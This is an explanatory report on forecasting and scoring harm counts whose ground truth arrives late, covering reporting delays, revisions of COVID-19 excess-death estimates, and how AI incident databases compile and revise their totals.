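# Forecasting and evaluating AI harms when the ground truth arrives late

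## What it means for an outcome to arrive late

A forecast of AI harm gives a probability for a statement such as "at least 50 deaths in 2027 will be linked to AI chatbots", and evaluating the forecast means comparing it later with what happened. This is difficult for many AI harms because the record of what happened (the ground truth) takes months or years to fill in, and some early entries turn out to be wrong.

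Suppose that on 1 January 2028 a public list of deaths linked to chatbots stands at 38 for 2027. Nobody can yet tell whether the statement about 50 deaths is true. Some relatives of people who died in December have not yet opened the person's phone or laptop. Other families have found chat logs but told only a lawyer, and coroners still have inquests open. In mid-October 2026, the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a 15-year-old who had died in April. A list compiled from court filings would have lacked that death for nearly six months. A list of 52 deaths on 1 January would not settle the matter either, because investigators may later reject some cases.

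### From wording to score

Each question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, goes through a fixed sequence. An author writes the resolution criteria, which define the outcomes that count as Yes and those that count as No. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, and they override anything in the background text. The question then opens, and forecasters give probabilities, which they can revise until a closing date. Finally, an administrator officially decides how the question turned out, which is called its **resolution**. A yes-or-no question can also resolve as Ambiguous, if the facts remain unclear, or as Annulled, if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them, and Metaculus does not score forecasts in either case.

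The criteria for the chatbot question would have to name a list, set the day on which the administrator reads it, and define "linked". Asking whether a named list will show 50 deaths on 1 January 2028 would make the question easy to resolve, but it would then be about the list, and the answer could be No in a year with 80 deaths if the compiler was slow. Metaculus recognises both questions that track what a particular organisation publishes and questions about the truth that use a source as an acceptable approximation of it.

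Some Metaculus questions resolve on initial results and allow a new resolution if the final results differ, which the platform suggests for elections. A **provisional resolution** is one made on early data and declared open to revision at a stated later date.

Once a question has a resolution, each forecast gets a score. The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. For a forecaster who gave the 50 deaths a probability of 70%, the score is

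(0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is Yes, and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is No.

A lower score is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, and Metaculus reports 0.107 for its own weighted aggregate on questions that resolved in 2021. If an administrator resolves the chatbot question as No in January 2028, and the list passes 50 that autumn, a forecast that first scored much worse than 0.25 turns out to have been a good one. **Re-scoring** means computing the score again with the same forecast and the updated outcome.

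The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p and reports q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. A **proper scoring rule** gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probability of the outcome being scored. When data arrive late, that outcome may differ from the true one. A forecaster who knows that the administrator will read the list only once, in January, does best to forecast what the list will show then.

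### One month's count at three dates

Every recorded harm has an **event date**, when it happened, and a **report date**, when it entered the record. The time between them is the **reporting delay**. If someone dies on 20 March 2027 and a newspaper first connects the death with a chatbot on 9 September, the delay is 173 days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mean delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in a public database of AI incidents.

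They also note that compilers typically file AI incidents by report date. Monthly totals built this way have the advantage of not changing later, since no new report can have an old report date. But this method would put the March death in September's total, and could easily put a death from December 2027 in the total for 2028. Answering a question about deaths in 2027 requires counts by event date, which keep growing after the period ends.

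To follow that growth, analysts keep **vintages**, which are copies of a dataset exactly as it stood on given dates. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (1999), which assembled vintages of economic statistics, also calls them snapshots. The table gives invented figures for chatbot-linked deaths that occurred in March 2027, as recorded in three vintages of one list.

| Vintage | Time since the month ended | Reports received so far | Completeness | Cases removed so far | Published count |
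|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2027 | 1 month | 3 | 25% | 0 | 3 |
| 30 September 2027 | 6 months | 9 | 75% | 1 | 8 |
| 31 March 2029 | 24 months | 12 | 100% | 3 | 9 |

**Completeness** is the share of the eventual reports that have already arrived. Nobody can fill in the completeness column at the time. In April 2027 the compilers have three reports and cannot know that nine more will come, and even the 100% in the bottom row assumes that a thirteenth never will. If they have tracked how reports accumulated for earlier months, they can estimate how complete a recent month is likely to be. A **nowcast** is an estimate of the eventual count for a recent period, made from the incomplete count.

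The recorded number of events for a given week can nearly double over the following six months. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) publishes a database of political violence and protest and updates it weekly. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded the database every Sunday from June 2024 to June 2025 and studied its African events. For the week that began on 17 June 2024, the copy from 30 June listed 445 events and the copy from late December listed 870. The researchers needed these copies because ACLED changes a record's timestamp whenever anyone edits it, so no one can tell from the current database when an event was first added.

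Events with more deaths tended to enter the database sooner, while events in politically restrictive countries tended to enter later. An early version of the database can therefore misrepresent the mix of harms as well as their number.

### Why a count changes

In the invented table, nine reports arrived after the first vintage and the compilers removed three cases. One might have been a duplicate entry for the same person. Another might have been a death in which an inquest concluded that the chatbot had played no part. The third might have been a murder victim whose killer had used a chatbot, which the compilers dropped when they narrowed their definition to deaths of users. The published count of 9 would then result from four processes that waiting affects differently: late reports, corrections, findings about cause and changes of definition.

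**Late reports** are the easiest to handle. Statistical offices plan for them. CSO, the Irish statistics office, publishes preliminary estimates before final ones mainly because some responses come in late. The share of missing reports normally shrinks with time, though the last ones can take very long to arrive. In the ACLED data, about 84% of events had appeared after 20 weeks and about 90% after 100 weeks. Much of the slow growth came from bulk uploads, in which ACLED added many old events for one country on a single day, and no delay curve predicts those well.

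Late information can also reverse a conclusion when the figure being measured is a change rather than a total. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the example of US employment in September 2017, a month with two hurricanes. The first release showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but later releases showed a gain of up to 38,000.

**Corrections of errors and methods** are less regular. Obvious errors tend to be fixed quickly. For example, The FRED Blog mentions an index of economic policy uncertainty that jumped by 300% in the 6 January 2021 release and returned to normal the next day. Less obvious errors may never be corrected. Revisions due to better methods have no natural end date. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, also revises some series when it receives data collected only every five to ten years, such as a census,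 and those revisions can change figures from far back that users had considered final.

How much a change of method can alter a count depends on the type of count. An **attributed count**, such as the list of chatbot deaths, is a tally of individual cases, each judged to have been caused by the factor in question. Corrections usually change it case by case. An **excess estimate** is the observed total minus the total expected without that factor. Statisticians used this approach for deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. The expected total comes from a model, so a better model can change the whole estimate even if no new death certificates have come in.

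**Changes of definition** can alter a count however old the data are. A compiler may decide in 2031 that "linked to a chatbot" should cover people who followed a chatbot's medical advice, which would raise the count for 2027 four years after that year ended. Waiting longer to resolve a question doesn't help, because it leaves more time for such a change. Resolution criteria that contain their own definition offer some protection, because the administrator can keep applying it to later vintages, provided that the compilers publish enough detail about each case.

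**Findings about cause** usually arrive last because somebody has to investigate. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Understanding Death Data* (2019) explains that officials sometimes first submit the record of an overdose death with the manner of death "pending investigation", partly because toxicology results take time. The agency therefore publishes a provisional count and a predicted one based on how such records turned out in the past. That method works where laboratories eventually give an answer and there are many earlier cases to learn from. Both conditions are weaker for chatbots. A coroner may never examine the chat logs, and a company and a family may settle a lawsuit without any finding on what caused the death, so only some of these cases are resolved with time.

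Of the four, only late reports reliably move a count in one direction, upward. The combined revisions can go either way. Delphi's *NCHS Mortality Data*, a guide to official US death counts, says the figures for recent weeks "may increase or decrease" as new and updated certificates come in. When most revisions are late reports and the question has a threshold of 50, an early count above 50 will probably stay above it, but an early count below 50 is only weak evidence that the final count will be below it too.

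### Delay and underreporting

**Underreporting** refers to harms that never enter the record, whereas delayed reports eventually arrive. A death might go unreported because the person lived alone and nobody opened their accounts, or because their family read the chats and told no one.

Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, use dengue fever in Rio de Janeiro to distinguish cases that are reported late from cases that are never reported. Reporting is compulsory there, but the reports for any given week still take weeks or months to come in. Eight weeks of data usually covered more than 80% of the eventual total. That total may still fall substantially short of the true number of cases, partly because some patients never see a doctor. Stoner and Economou therefore separate the true count from the "total observable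 count", which in their study is the number of cases on record after 26 weeks.

In simplified form, the number of reports in hand is, on average,

true number of harms × share ever reported × completeness.

Suppose that 40 people died in March 2027 in ways that fit the definition, and that 30% of such deaths ever come to light. After one month the list has 40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 3 reports, and after 24 months it has 40 × 0.30 × 1 = 12, as in the table. Waiting raises completeness from 0.25 to 1 but does not change the share of deaths that ever come to light.

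Suppose instead that only 15 people died and that 80% of such deaths come to light. The list again receives 12 reports, and has 3 of them after one month and 9 after six. Both scenarios produce the same expected vintages, so no analysis of the vintages alone can distinguish them. Stoner and Economou state the general result that, without any observation of the true count, a model cannot distinguish few cases with a high reporting rate from many cases with a low one. Doing so requires outside information, such as an independent estimate of the overall reporting rate. For chatbot deaths, researchers might get this estimate by searching a random sample of coroners' files for chat logs, whether or not anyone had reported a link.

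Whether underreporting matters to a forecaster depends on how the question is worded. Deaths that never reach a list don't affect the resolution if the resolution criteria name that list. But if the question is about the deaths themselves, resolving it from the list may still produce the wrong answer in 2040.

### Three uses of a harm count

The chatbot example concerns resolving forecasts, where the difficulty is deciding when to declare an answer and how to treat the scores if the answer later changes.

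Researchers also use outcome data to test forecasters, human or machine. They often do this retrospectively, by having a model "forecast" a past period whose outcome is already recorded. If the model uses a late vintage of the data, it has figures that no forecaster had at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) identifies this advantage in disease forecasting, where a retrospective Google system could draw on consolidated data while the CDC's combined forecast had relied on faulty real-time figures.

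Regulators, companies and the public use harm counts to judge whether AI is becoming safer, but reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 12 reports eventually arrive for each month of 2027, with the delays in the table. A chart drawn on 31 December would show 9 reports for June and 3 for November, a fall of two thirds, even though both months eventually have the same total. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020), in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*, warned of the same "illusion of a downward trend" in Swedish pandemic data.

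Correcting for delay would restore the count of 12 for each month, but judging safety also requires the **exposure**, the amount of use over which harms could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Abraham and colleagues point out that raw incident counts depend on the rate of harm per unit of exposure, the amount of exposure, and how readily people notice and report harm. If conversations with chatbots doubled over 2027 while the monthly total stayed at 12, the rate of harm per conversation halved, assuming the share of deaths ever reported stayed the same.

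## How estimates of pandemic excess deaths changed after 2022

Nobody knows exactly how many people died because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the estimates were still changing in 2026. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, have each published and later revised global totals for 2020 and 2021, ranging from about 14 million to 18.2 million. Governments reported far fewer deaths from the disease over the same two years. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky et al., 2022) puts the reported total at 5.42 million, while IHME's *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson et al., 2022) puts it at 5.94 million.

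### From registered deaths to an excess

Reported deaths include only those attributed to COVID-19, so the count depends on how many people a country tests and how its doctors fill in death certificates. An excess estimate avoids both problems because it uses deaths from all causes. Msemburi and colleagues describe how WHO calculates it for a country with good records. WHO takes the number of deaths registered each month and scales it up if it thinks some are missing. It then estimates a baseline, the number of people who would have died without the pandemic, by extending the pattern of earlier years, usually 2015 to 2019. The excess is the number of actual deaths minus the baseline. If 140 people died where the baseline was 100, the excess is 40 deaths, or 40% of the baseline.

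Expected deaths are those that would have occurred without the pandemic, so no later data can confirm them. A small error in this baseline also produces a much larger percentage error in the excess. WHO's December 2022 estimate for 2021 was 10.36 million excess deaths worldwide, 18.3% more than expected, which implies a baseline of about 56.6 million. If that baseline was 1% too low, the excess estimate was too high by nearly 0.6 million deaths, or more than 5%.

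A fourth step estimates deaths in countries that lack records. Only 100 countries had monthly national figures, including 6 of the 47 in WHO's Africa region and 2 of the 11 in its South-East Asia region. WHO's statisticians used countries with data to work out how deaths varied with factors such as the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of positive tests, lockdown measures and temperature, then used those relationships to predict deaths elsewhere.

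A few countries had death counts for only some regions, so the statisticians assumed that those regions' share of national deaths had not changed since before the pandemic. If the regions used to account for 60% of deaths and recorded 600,000 in 2021, the estimated national total would be 1 million. That estimate would be too high if the pandemic raised deaths more in those regions than in the rest of the country.

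IHME took the same steps with different models. Wang and colleagues combined six baseline models, weighting them by how well they predicted data held back for testing. Where records were missing, they predicted excess deaths from 15 variables, including the share of people with antibodies to the virus.

### The global figures by publication date

| Published | Publisher | Excess deaths in 2020–21, millions | 95% uncertainty interval |
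|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | IHME | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 |
| May 2022 | WHO | 14.9 | |
| December 2022 | WHO | 14.83 | 13.23–16.58 |
| March 2024 | IHME | 15.9 | 14.7–17.2 |
| May 2026 | WHO | about 14.0 (calculated below) | |

The figure in the last row comes from a short calculation, because WHO's *World health statistics 2026* shows the 2020 count only in a chart. The text gives 10.4 million excess deaths for 2021 and puts total deaths that year at 17.9% above expected, which implies about 58 million expected deaths. It puts total deaths in 2020 at 6.2% above expected. If the expected number was similar in 2020, there were about 3.6 million excess deaths that year and about 14 million over the two years.

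The 2026 report's headline estimate is 22.1 million excess deaths (20.6 to 23.6 million) for 2020 to 2023. It is higher than the earlier estimate of 14.9 million because it covers two more years. WHO lowered its total for 2020 and 2021, and the entire decrease was in 2020, when the estimate fell by about a fifth from 4.47 million.

The estimate of excess deaths in 2021 was nearly the same in both versions, at 10.36 million in one and 10.4 million in the other. However, the implied baseline for that year, the number of deaths expected without the pandemic, rose by about 1.5 million between them. The estimate of all deaths in 2021 must therefore have risen by about the same amount.

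IHME's revision was larger. Its 2024 estimate comes from the 2021 round of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which regularly re-estimates deaths and illness worldwide. At 15.9 million, it was 13% lower than the old estimate and well below the old uncertainty interval, which started at 17.1 million. Such intervals mostly reflect uncertainty within the chosen method, so they can be too narrow if the method is wrong.

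The 2022 method may have overestimated excess deaths because it took no account of age. As a population gets older, more people die each year even without a pandemic, so a baseline that ignores ageing will tend to be too low. *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) compared six methods across 25 countries. The two that ignored age, IHME's and one from *The Economist*, consistently gave the highest estimates. This may explain part of IHME's later reduction, but how much is unclear from the headline figures because the 2024 study also used different data and covered more countries.

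IHME's 2024 figure is no longer its latest estimate. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates*, part of GBD 2023, came out in October 2025 and re-estimated deaths from 1950 to 2023 with a new statistical model.

### How the baseline failed in Germany and Sweden

In May 2022, WHO estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020–21. The estimate was surprising because the World Mortality Dataset, another widely used source, had 85,123. Jon Wakefield, the University of Washington statistician who led the modelling, later said his team saw the problem "almost straight away".

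As Msemburi and colleagues explain, the error began when WHO scaled up Germany's registered deaths for 2016 to 2018 because it judged them incomplete. German registration was excellent, and the adjustment made deaths appear to drop sharply in 2019. Even without the adjustment, 2019 had fewer deaths than 2018, when a severe flu season killed unusually many people.

The second fault was in the baseline. WHO had fitted the yearly trend with a spline, a curve that bends to follow the data. Beyond the last year of data, this type of spline continues in a straight line at its final slope. Germany's low figure for 2019 bent its curve downwards, so the projection for 2020 and 2021 was too low.

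An invented example shows how much the method of predicting expected deaths can matter. Suppose a country had 920,000, 930,000, 940,000, 950,000 and 935,000 deaths in the five years before a pandemic, then 1 million in each of the next two. A straight line fitted to the first five years predicts 950,000 and 955,000 deaths for those two years, which gives a total excess of 95,000. A curve that continued the last year's fall of 15,000 would predict 920,000 and 905,000, which gives an excess of 175,000 from the same death records.

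WHO's statisticians recalculated Germany's excess deaths using unadjusted deaths and a straight-line trend, and the estimate fell by 37%, to 122,000. The same two changes raised Sweden's estimate by 19%, from 11,300 to 13,400. WHO had unnecessarily adjusted Sweden's 2019 deaths upward, which raised the baseline and made the estimated excess too small.

Researchers disagree about how much of the error the spline caused. Msemburi and colleagues report that the spline and the straight line gave similar results for both countries when fitted to unadjusted deaths. But Ferenci fitted a spline to unadjusted German data in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* and found that it still turned downwards.

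Ferenci also tested the methods on simulated deaths, where the right answer was known. Each simulation generated deaths for 2000 to 2023, and Ferenci used each method to predict the last four years from the first twenty. WHO's method did very badly with its original settings and much better when the spline was less flexible. A straight line could do very well, but only with a suitable starting year. Taking the average of past years was almost always the worst choice. No method was best in every scenario.

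Germany's figure also remained in dispute after the correction. In *Global excess mortality due to COVID-19* (2022), a review of the new estimates by the German press service Science Media Center, the statistician Christoph Rothe said that 122,000 was still well above more reliable estimates of about 70,000 and 35,000. Germany registers practically all its deaths, so nearly all of this disagreement is about the baseline.

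### India's missing records

In India, the number of actual deaths was uncertain too. WHO had pandemic data from only 17 of the country's 36 states and union territories, and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths for 2020–21, with an interval from 3.31 to 6.45 million. IHME had data from 12 states and estimated 4.07 million, with an interval from 3.71 to 4.36 million. WHO's interval was almost five times as wide even though it had data from more states, which is another reason not to treat an interval's width as a measure of how much is known.

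According to the University of Washington, WHO's estimate was 9.8 times India's official COVID-19 toll, which implies an official figure of about 480,000. The Indian government objected to the estimate. Its registrar general did not publish the national death registrations for 2021 until May 2025. India registered about 10.2 million deaths that year, up from about 8.1 million in 2020. The rise of 2.1 million is hard to reconcile with the official toll, but it is not an estimate of excess deaths. Some of it may reflect better registration, and it excludes unregistered deaths.

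### Why direct and excess deaths differ

On 2 October 2026, WHO released new estimates of deaths caused directly by the virus. These are also modelled, and they aim to include COVID-19 deaths that governments never reported. *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death* (Anderson, 2026) gives the figures as 5.3 million in 2020 and 9.4 million in 2021, a total of 14.7 million. The revision moved COVID-19 from second to first in WHO's ranking of the leading causes of death in 2021.

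| Year | Direct deaths, millions (October 2026) | Excess deaths, millions (May 2026) | Excess minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.3 | about 3.6 | about −1.7 |
| 2021 | 9.4 | 10.4 | +1.0 |
| 2023 | 0.9 | 3.3 | +2.4 |

Excess deaths can outnumber direct deaths because the pandemic also killed people indirectly, for example when full hospitals could not treat heart attacks. The excess also includes deaths from unrelated events that the baseline did not anticipate, such as the 2020 war in Armenia, which Msemburi and colleagues mention.

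Excess deaths can be lower than direct COVID-19 deaths if the pandemic prevented other deaths. Flu seasons were milder in 2020 and 2021, and some countries had fewer deaths overall than expected. CIDRAP's *By 2022, COVID pandemic had shaved 1.6 years from global life expectancy*, an article on the GBD findings, reports negative excess death rates in 20 countries. Some people who died of COVID-19 were also so ill that they would have died within the year anyway. Their deaths count as direct deaths but don't add to the excess, because the baseline already includes them.

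The differences in the table are therefore net figures, and they include the errors of two models. The 2023 gap is particularly hard to interpret. WHO suggested in May that the growing gap between excess and reported deaths after 2022 was increasingly due to underreporting. Yet the direct estimate, which should correct for underreporting, accounts for only 0.9 million of the 3.3 million excess deaths. The rest could be indirect deaths, but the baseline, which was projected four years beyond 2019, could also be wrong. A 1% error in the baseline would amount to roughly 0.6 million deaths.

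### A question about 16 million deaths

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked whether there were more than 16 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020–21, with IHME as the source. The answer would be Yes under the 2022 estimate of 18.2 million and No under the 2024 estimate of 15.9 million. An 80% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 under the first estimate and 0.64 under the second. If the source were WHO instead, the answer would be No under every version of its estimate since May 2022.

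The first answer would have looked safe, since IHME's whole 2022 interval was above 16 million. The second has close to an even chance of being wrong. If the 2024 interval describes a normal distribution, the true total has about a 44% chance of being above 16 million. The same calculation gives more than 99.9% for IHME's 2022 estimate and about 9% for WHO's from December 2022.

Rounding can also change how a question resolves. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* (2024) estimated 15.9 million excess deaths, but IHME's web page for the study gives a headline figure of "16 million". An administrator could have resolved a question about "at least 16 million" deaths as Yes using the headline or No using the study.

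### Causes of the revisions

Revised population figures can also change an excess estimate. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) raised the country's excess for 2020–23 from 0.7% to 2.0% of expected deaths. The researchers kept the same statistical model but used new official population estimates, which were lower than they had assumed. A smaller population has fewer expected deaths, so the estimated excess rose.

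| Estimate | Revision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2020–21 (WHO) | 195,000 to 122,000 | Correction of method |
| Sweden, 2020–21 (WHO) | 11,300 to 13,400 | Correction of method |
| World, 2020–21 (WHO, May to December 2022) | 14.91 to 14.83 million | Mostly the German correction |
| World, 2020–21 (IHME, 2022 to 2024) | 18.2 to 15.9 million | New methods and data, wider coverage |
| World, 2020–21 (WHO, 2022 to 2026) | 14.83 to about 14.0 million | New methods and additional data |
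| New Zealand, 2020–23 | 0.7% to 2.0% | New population estimates |
| Rank of COVID-19 among causes of death in 2021 (WHO) | Second to first | New estimates of deaths by cause |

*Force majeure impact on citizen science* quotes WHO for the more precise May 2022 figure in the third row. The corrections for Germany and Sweden removed a net 71,000 deaths, which accounts for nearly all of the 80,000 difference.

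Late reports are not clearly the main cause of any of these revisions. They may have contributed to the "additional data" in WHO's 2026 update, but the global totals still fell. A forecaster who expected estimates of excess deaths to grow over time, as incident lists do, would have been wrong about both publishers' estimates.

### Are the estimates converging?

At the end of 2022, IHME's estimate of excess deaths for 2020–21 was 3.4 million higher than WHO's. IHME's 2024 revision, GBD 2021, cut the gap to 1.1 million. WHO's 2026 figures widened it to about 1.9 million, if GBD 2021 is still IHME's current estimate. WHO's revisions also grew, from about 0.5% in 2022 to about 6% in 2026. The estimates agree that the true toll was well over twice the reported one and that 2021 was much worse than 2020, but they do not yet agree on the total to the nearest million.

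Agreement between the two publishers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their data and some of their people. Haidong Wang, the first author of IHME's 2022 study, led the core team behind WHO's 2026 report.

More time will improve the estimates only where countries eventually supply death records. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with COVID-19 (modelled estimates)* (2021), a dataset page last updated in May 2023, scheduled the next release for 2024, but the estimates for 2020–23 came out in 2026. Even then, WHO had death totals for 2023 from fewer countries than for 2020. No low-income country had supplied usable totals for any year of the pandemic, so estimates for those countries change between releases mainly because the model changes.

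## How counts of AI incidents are compiled and revised

Most published totals of AI harm are attributed counts compiled from news coverage. The best known comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue launched in 2020. Such counts need no modelled baseline, so they avoid the problem that changed some pandemic estimates so much. But they depend on which events the editors learn about, how long that takes, and what the editors count as one incident.

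### How an airline's mistake became Incident 639

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him, and news outlets covered the ruling widely. Later that month, the AI Incident Database added the case as Incident 639 and dated it to 11 November 2022, so the reporting delay was about 15 months (AI Incident Database, 2024).

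No law required anyone to report the case. For the same reason, the AI Incident Database began with incidents that were already notorious. Anyone can submit a link to a news story, court document or other public account, and the submission waits in a queue for an editor. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because an allegation is enough, editors don't have to establish that the AI caused the harm, and the customer's complaint would have qualified even if the tribunal had never ruled.

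If a submission describes no actual harm or near harm, the editors file it separately as an "issue" instead of listing it as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software.

If a submission describes an event already in the database, the editor attaches it to the existing entry. By 2024, the AIID had grouped more than 3,000 reports into just over 750 incidents, an average of about four each.

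The editor also gives each incident a date. Incident 638, added in the same month as the Air Canada case, is a fatal Tesla crash from 16 May 2022, while Incident 640 is a Waymo collision from December 2023. The incident numbers therefore follow the order of entry. Adding Incidents 638 and 639 raised the 2022 count by two, over a year after that year ended.

Anyone charting AI incidents by year has to assign each one to a single year, but some harms have no obvious date. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the authorities began using the algorithm, and that the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care.

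An incident can be counted late because journalists were slow to report it or because the database's editors were slow to add it. A page listed in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* tracks the time from each incident to its first published report, but not the time from that report to the database entry. The editors' workload and priorities affect this second delay. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026 and explains that some came from working through older reporting. The database had added 101 entries from August to October 2025. The increase partly reflects this work on older reports, so it cannot show how much faster harms were occurring.

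Many incidents never reach the AI Incident Database (AIID). Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that nobody submits some of those they cover. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes him calling all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

### What counts as one incident

The same harms can produce very different totals depending on the unit.

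| Unit | What adds one to the total | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | One published account | Each news story about the Air Canada ruling |
| Incident | One event, however many accounts describe it | The Air Canada case |
| Variant | A near-repeat of a known incident | The same chatbot misleading another customer about the same discount |
| Cluster | A long-running pattern of related events | A fraud operation active since about 2020 |
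| Person harmed | One affected individual | Each of about 64 million job applicants whose data a hiring platform reportedly exposed |

McGregor and colleagues introduced variants in 2022 because they expected generative AI to produce more incidents than editors could handle one by one. A variant involves the same causes and AI systems as a known incident and leads to similar harms. If editors record repeats as variants instead of new incidents, the incident count can stay flat while the number of people harmed rises.

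The fraud operation in the table is "Quantum AI", which reportedly uses synthetic promotional videos and fake news pages to sell bogus investments. The late-2025 *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes plans to make Incident 1236 a central entry for the whole operation. At least one of the operation's deepfakes, which impersonated the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, also has its own incident number, so a total that includes both entries counts that case twice. If the editors later merged the individual cases into the central entry, totals for past years would fall even though no reported harm had turned out to be false.

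*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* shows how much a count can depend on whether it measures database entries or conversations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with US users who had sought support. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching entries and estimate how many such conversations each entry represented. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

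Six of those 12 entries were about individuals and three were about safety tests. The other three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and they must account for nearly all of the larger total. The number of matching entries rose sixfold between the two years, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold. The second increase is mostly due to large-scale estimates entering the record, so it does not show that harm rose 5,000-fold.

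### The OECD's automated monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects incidents from news in many languages, whereas editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) review each submission. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, while the AIID recorded 362 in all of 2025, an average of about 30 a month.

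The OECD's definition of an incident is narrower than the AIID's, because it requires actual harm and treats potential harm as a "hazard". The OECD monitor's higher count must therefore come mainly from how it collects and groups news. Stanford HAI judges the AIID's records to be better, but notes that its editors add them more slowly and that its coverage favours English-language media and prominent events.

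Automation reduces the wait for an editor, but the monitor still depends on journalists, so more press attention alone can raise its count. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share over time. Using shares removes the effect of growth in total coverage, but a falling share doesn't show that a harm has become rarer, because the share also falls when journalists turn to other topics.

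For many thresholds, a forecast question about "AI incidents in 2027" would resolve as Yes with one source and No with the other.

### How much past years change

Stanford University's annual AI Index takes its incident totals from the AIID, so comparing successive editions shows how the count for a given year has changed. In the 2024 edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% on 2022. In the 2025 edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% on 2023, which implies a 2023 count of 149 (233 ÷ 1.564). The count for 2023 had therefore grown by 26, or 21%, between the two editions.

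| Year of incidents | Other early count | First AI Index figure | Figure in the next edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 121 | 123 | 149 (implied) |
| 2024 | | 233 | 233 |
| 2025 | 346 | 362 | Not yet published |

The early count for 2023 comes from Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024), which used data retrieved on 16 January 2024. Surfshark's quarterly figures add up to 123, the same as the AI Index total, although Surfshark's headline total is 121. The study also implies 93 incidents for 2022. The AI Index probably used data from about the same time, before the editors added Incidents 638 and 639 in February.

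*What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (Voice&Data, 2026) gives a count of 346 incidents for 2025, from an analysis by the news site Cybernews. Stanford HAI later printed 362, which is still an early count. If the 2025 count rose by the same percentage as the 2023 count did, it would reach about 440, but one earlier year is weak evidence for such a projection.

The 2026 edition again gives 233 incidents for 2024. Stanford HAI probably reused the earlier figure, since the total for 2023 had risen by 26 at the same stage, though additions and removals may have cancelled out over the year. According to footnotes in the 2025 and 2026 editions, totals for past years continue to change.

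These revisions affect the growth rates. The published increase of 56.4% compares a 2023 count that had an extra year to fill in with a fresh count for 2024. Using the first published figure for each year gives

233 ÷ 123 = 1.89, or growth of 89% from 2023 to 2024, and

362 ÷ 233 = 1.55, or growth of 55% from 2024 to 2025.

The first published figures suggest that growth slowed considerably, although the published comparisons, 56% followed by 55%, make it look steady. Comparing first published figures is fairer because the counts are of similar age, but it assumes that the editors were equally quick each year. If they were faster in early 2025 than in early 2024, the 89% is too high.

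Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, combine incident counts of 149, 233 and 362 and conclude that documented incidents have more than doubled since 2023. The conclusion holds on both their figures, which show 2.4-fold growth, and the first published ones, which show 2.9-fold growth. A claim about whether growth is speeding up would depend much more on which version of the counts is used.

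Falls within a year are even easier to misread. Surfshark counted 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters of 2023, and suggested that companies had started preventing them. The database later gained 26 more incidents for 2023, which is more than Surfshark had counted in either of the last two quarters. If most of those 26 happened late in the year, much of the apparent improvement was due to reporting delay.

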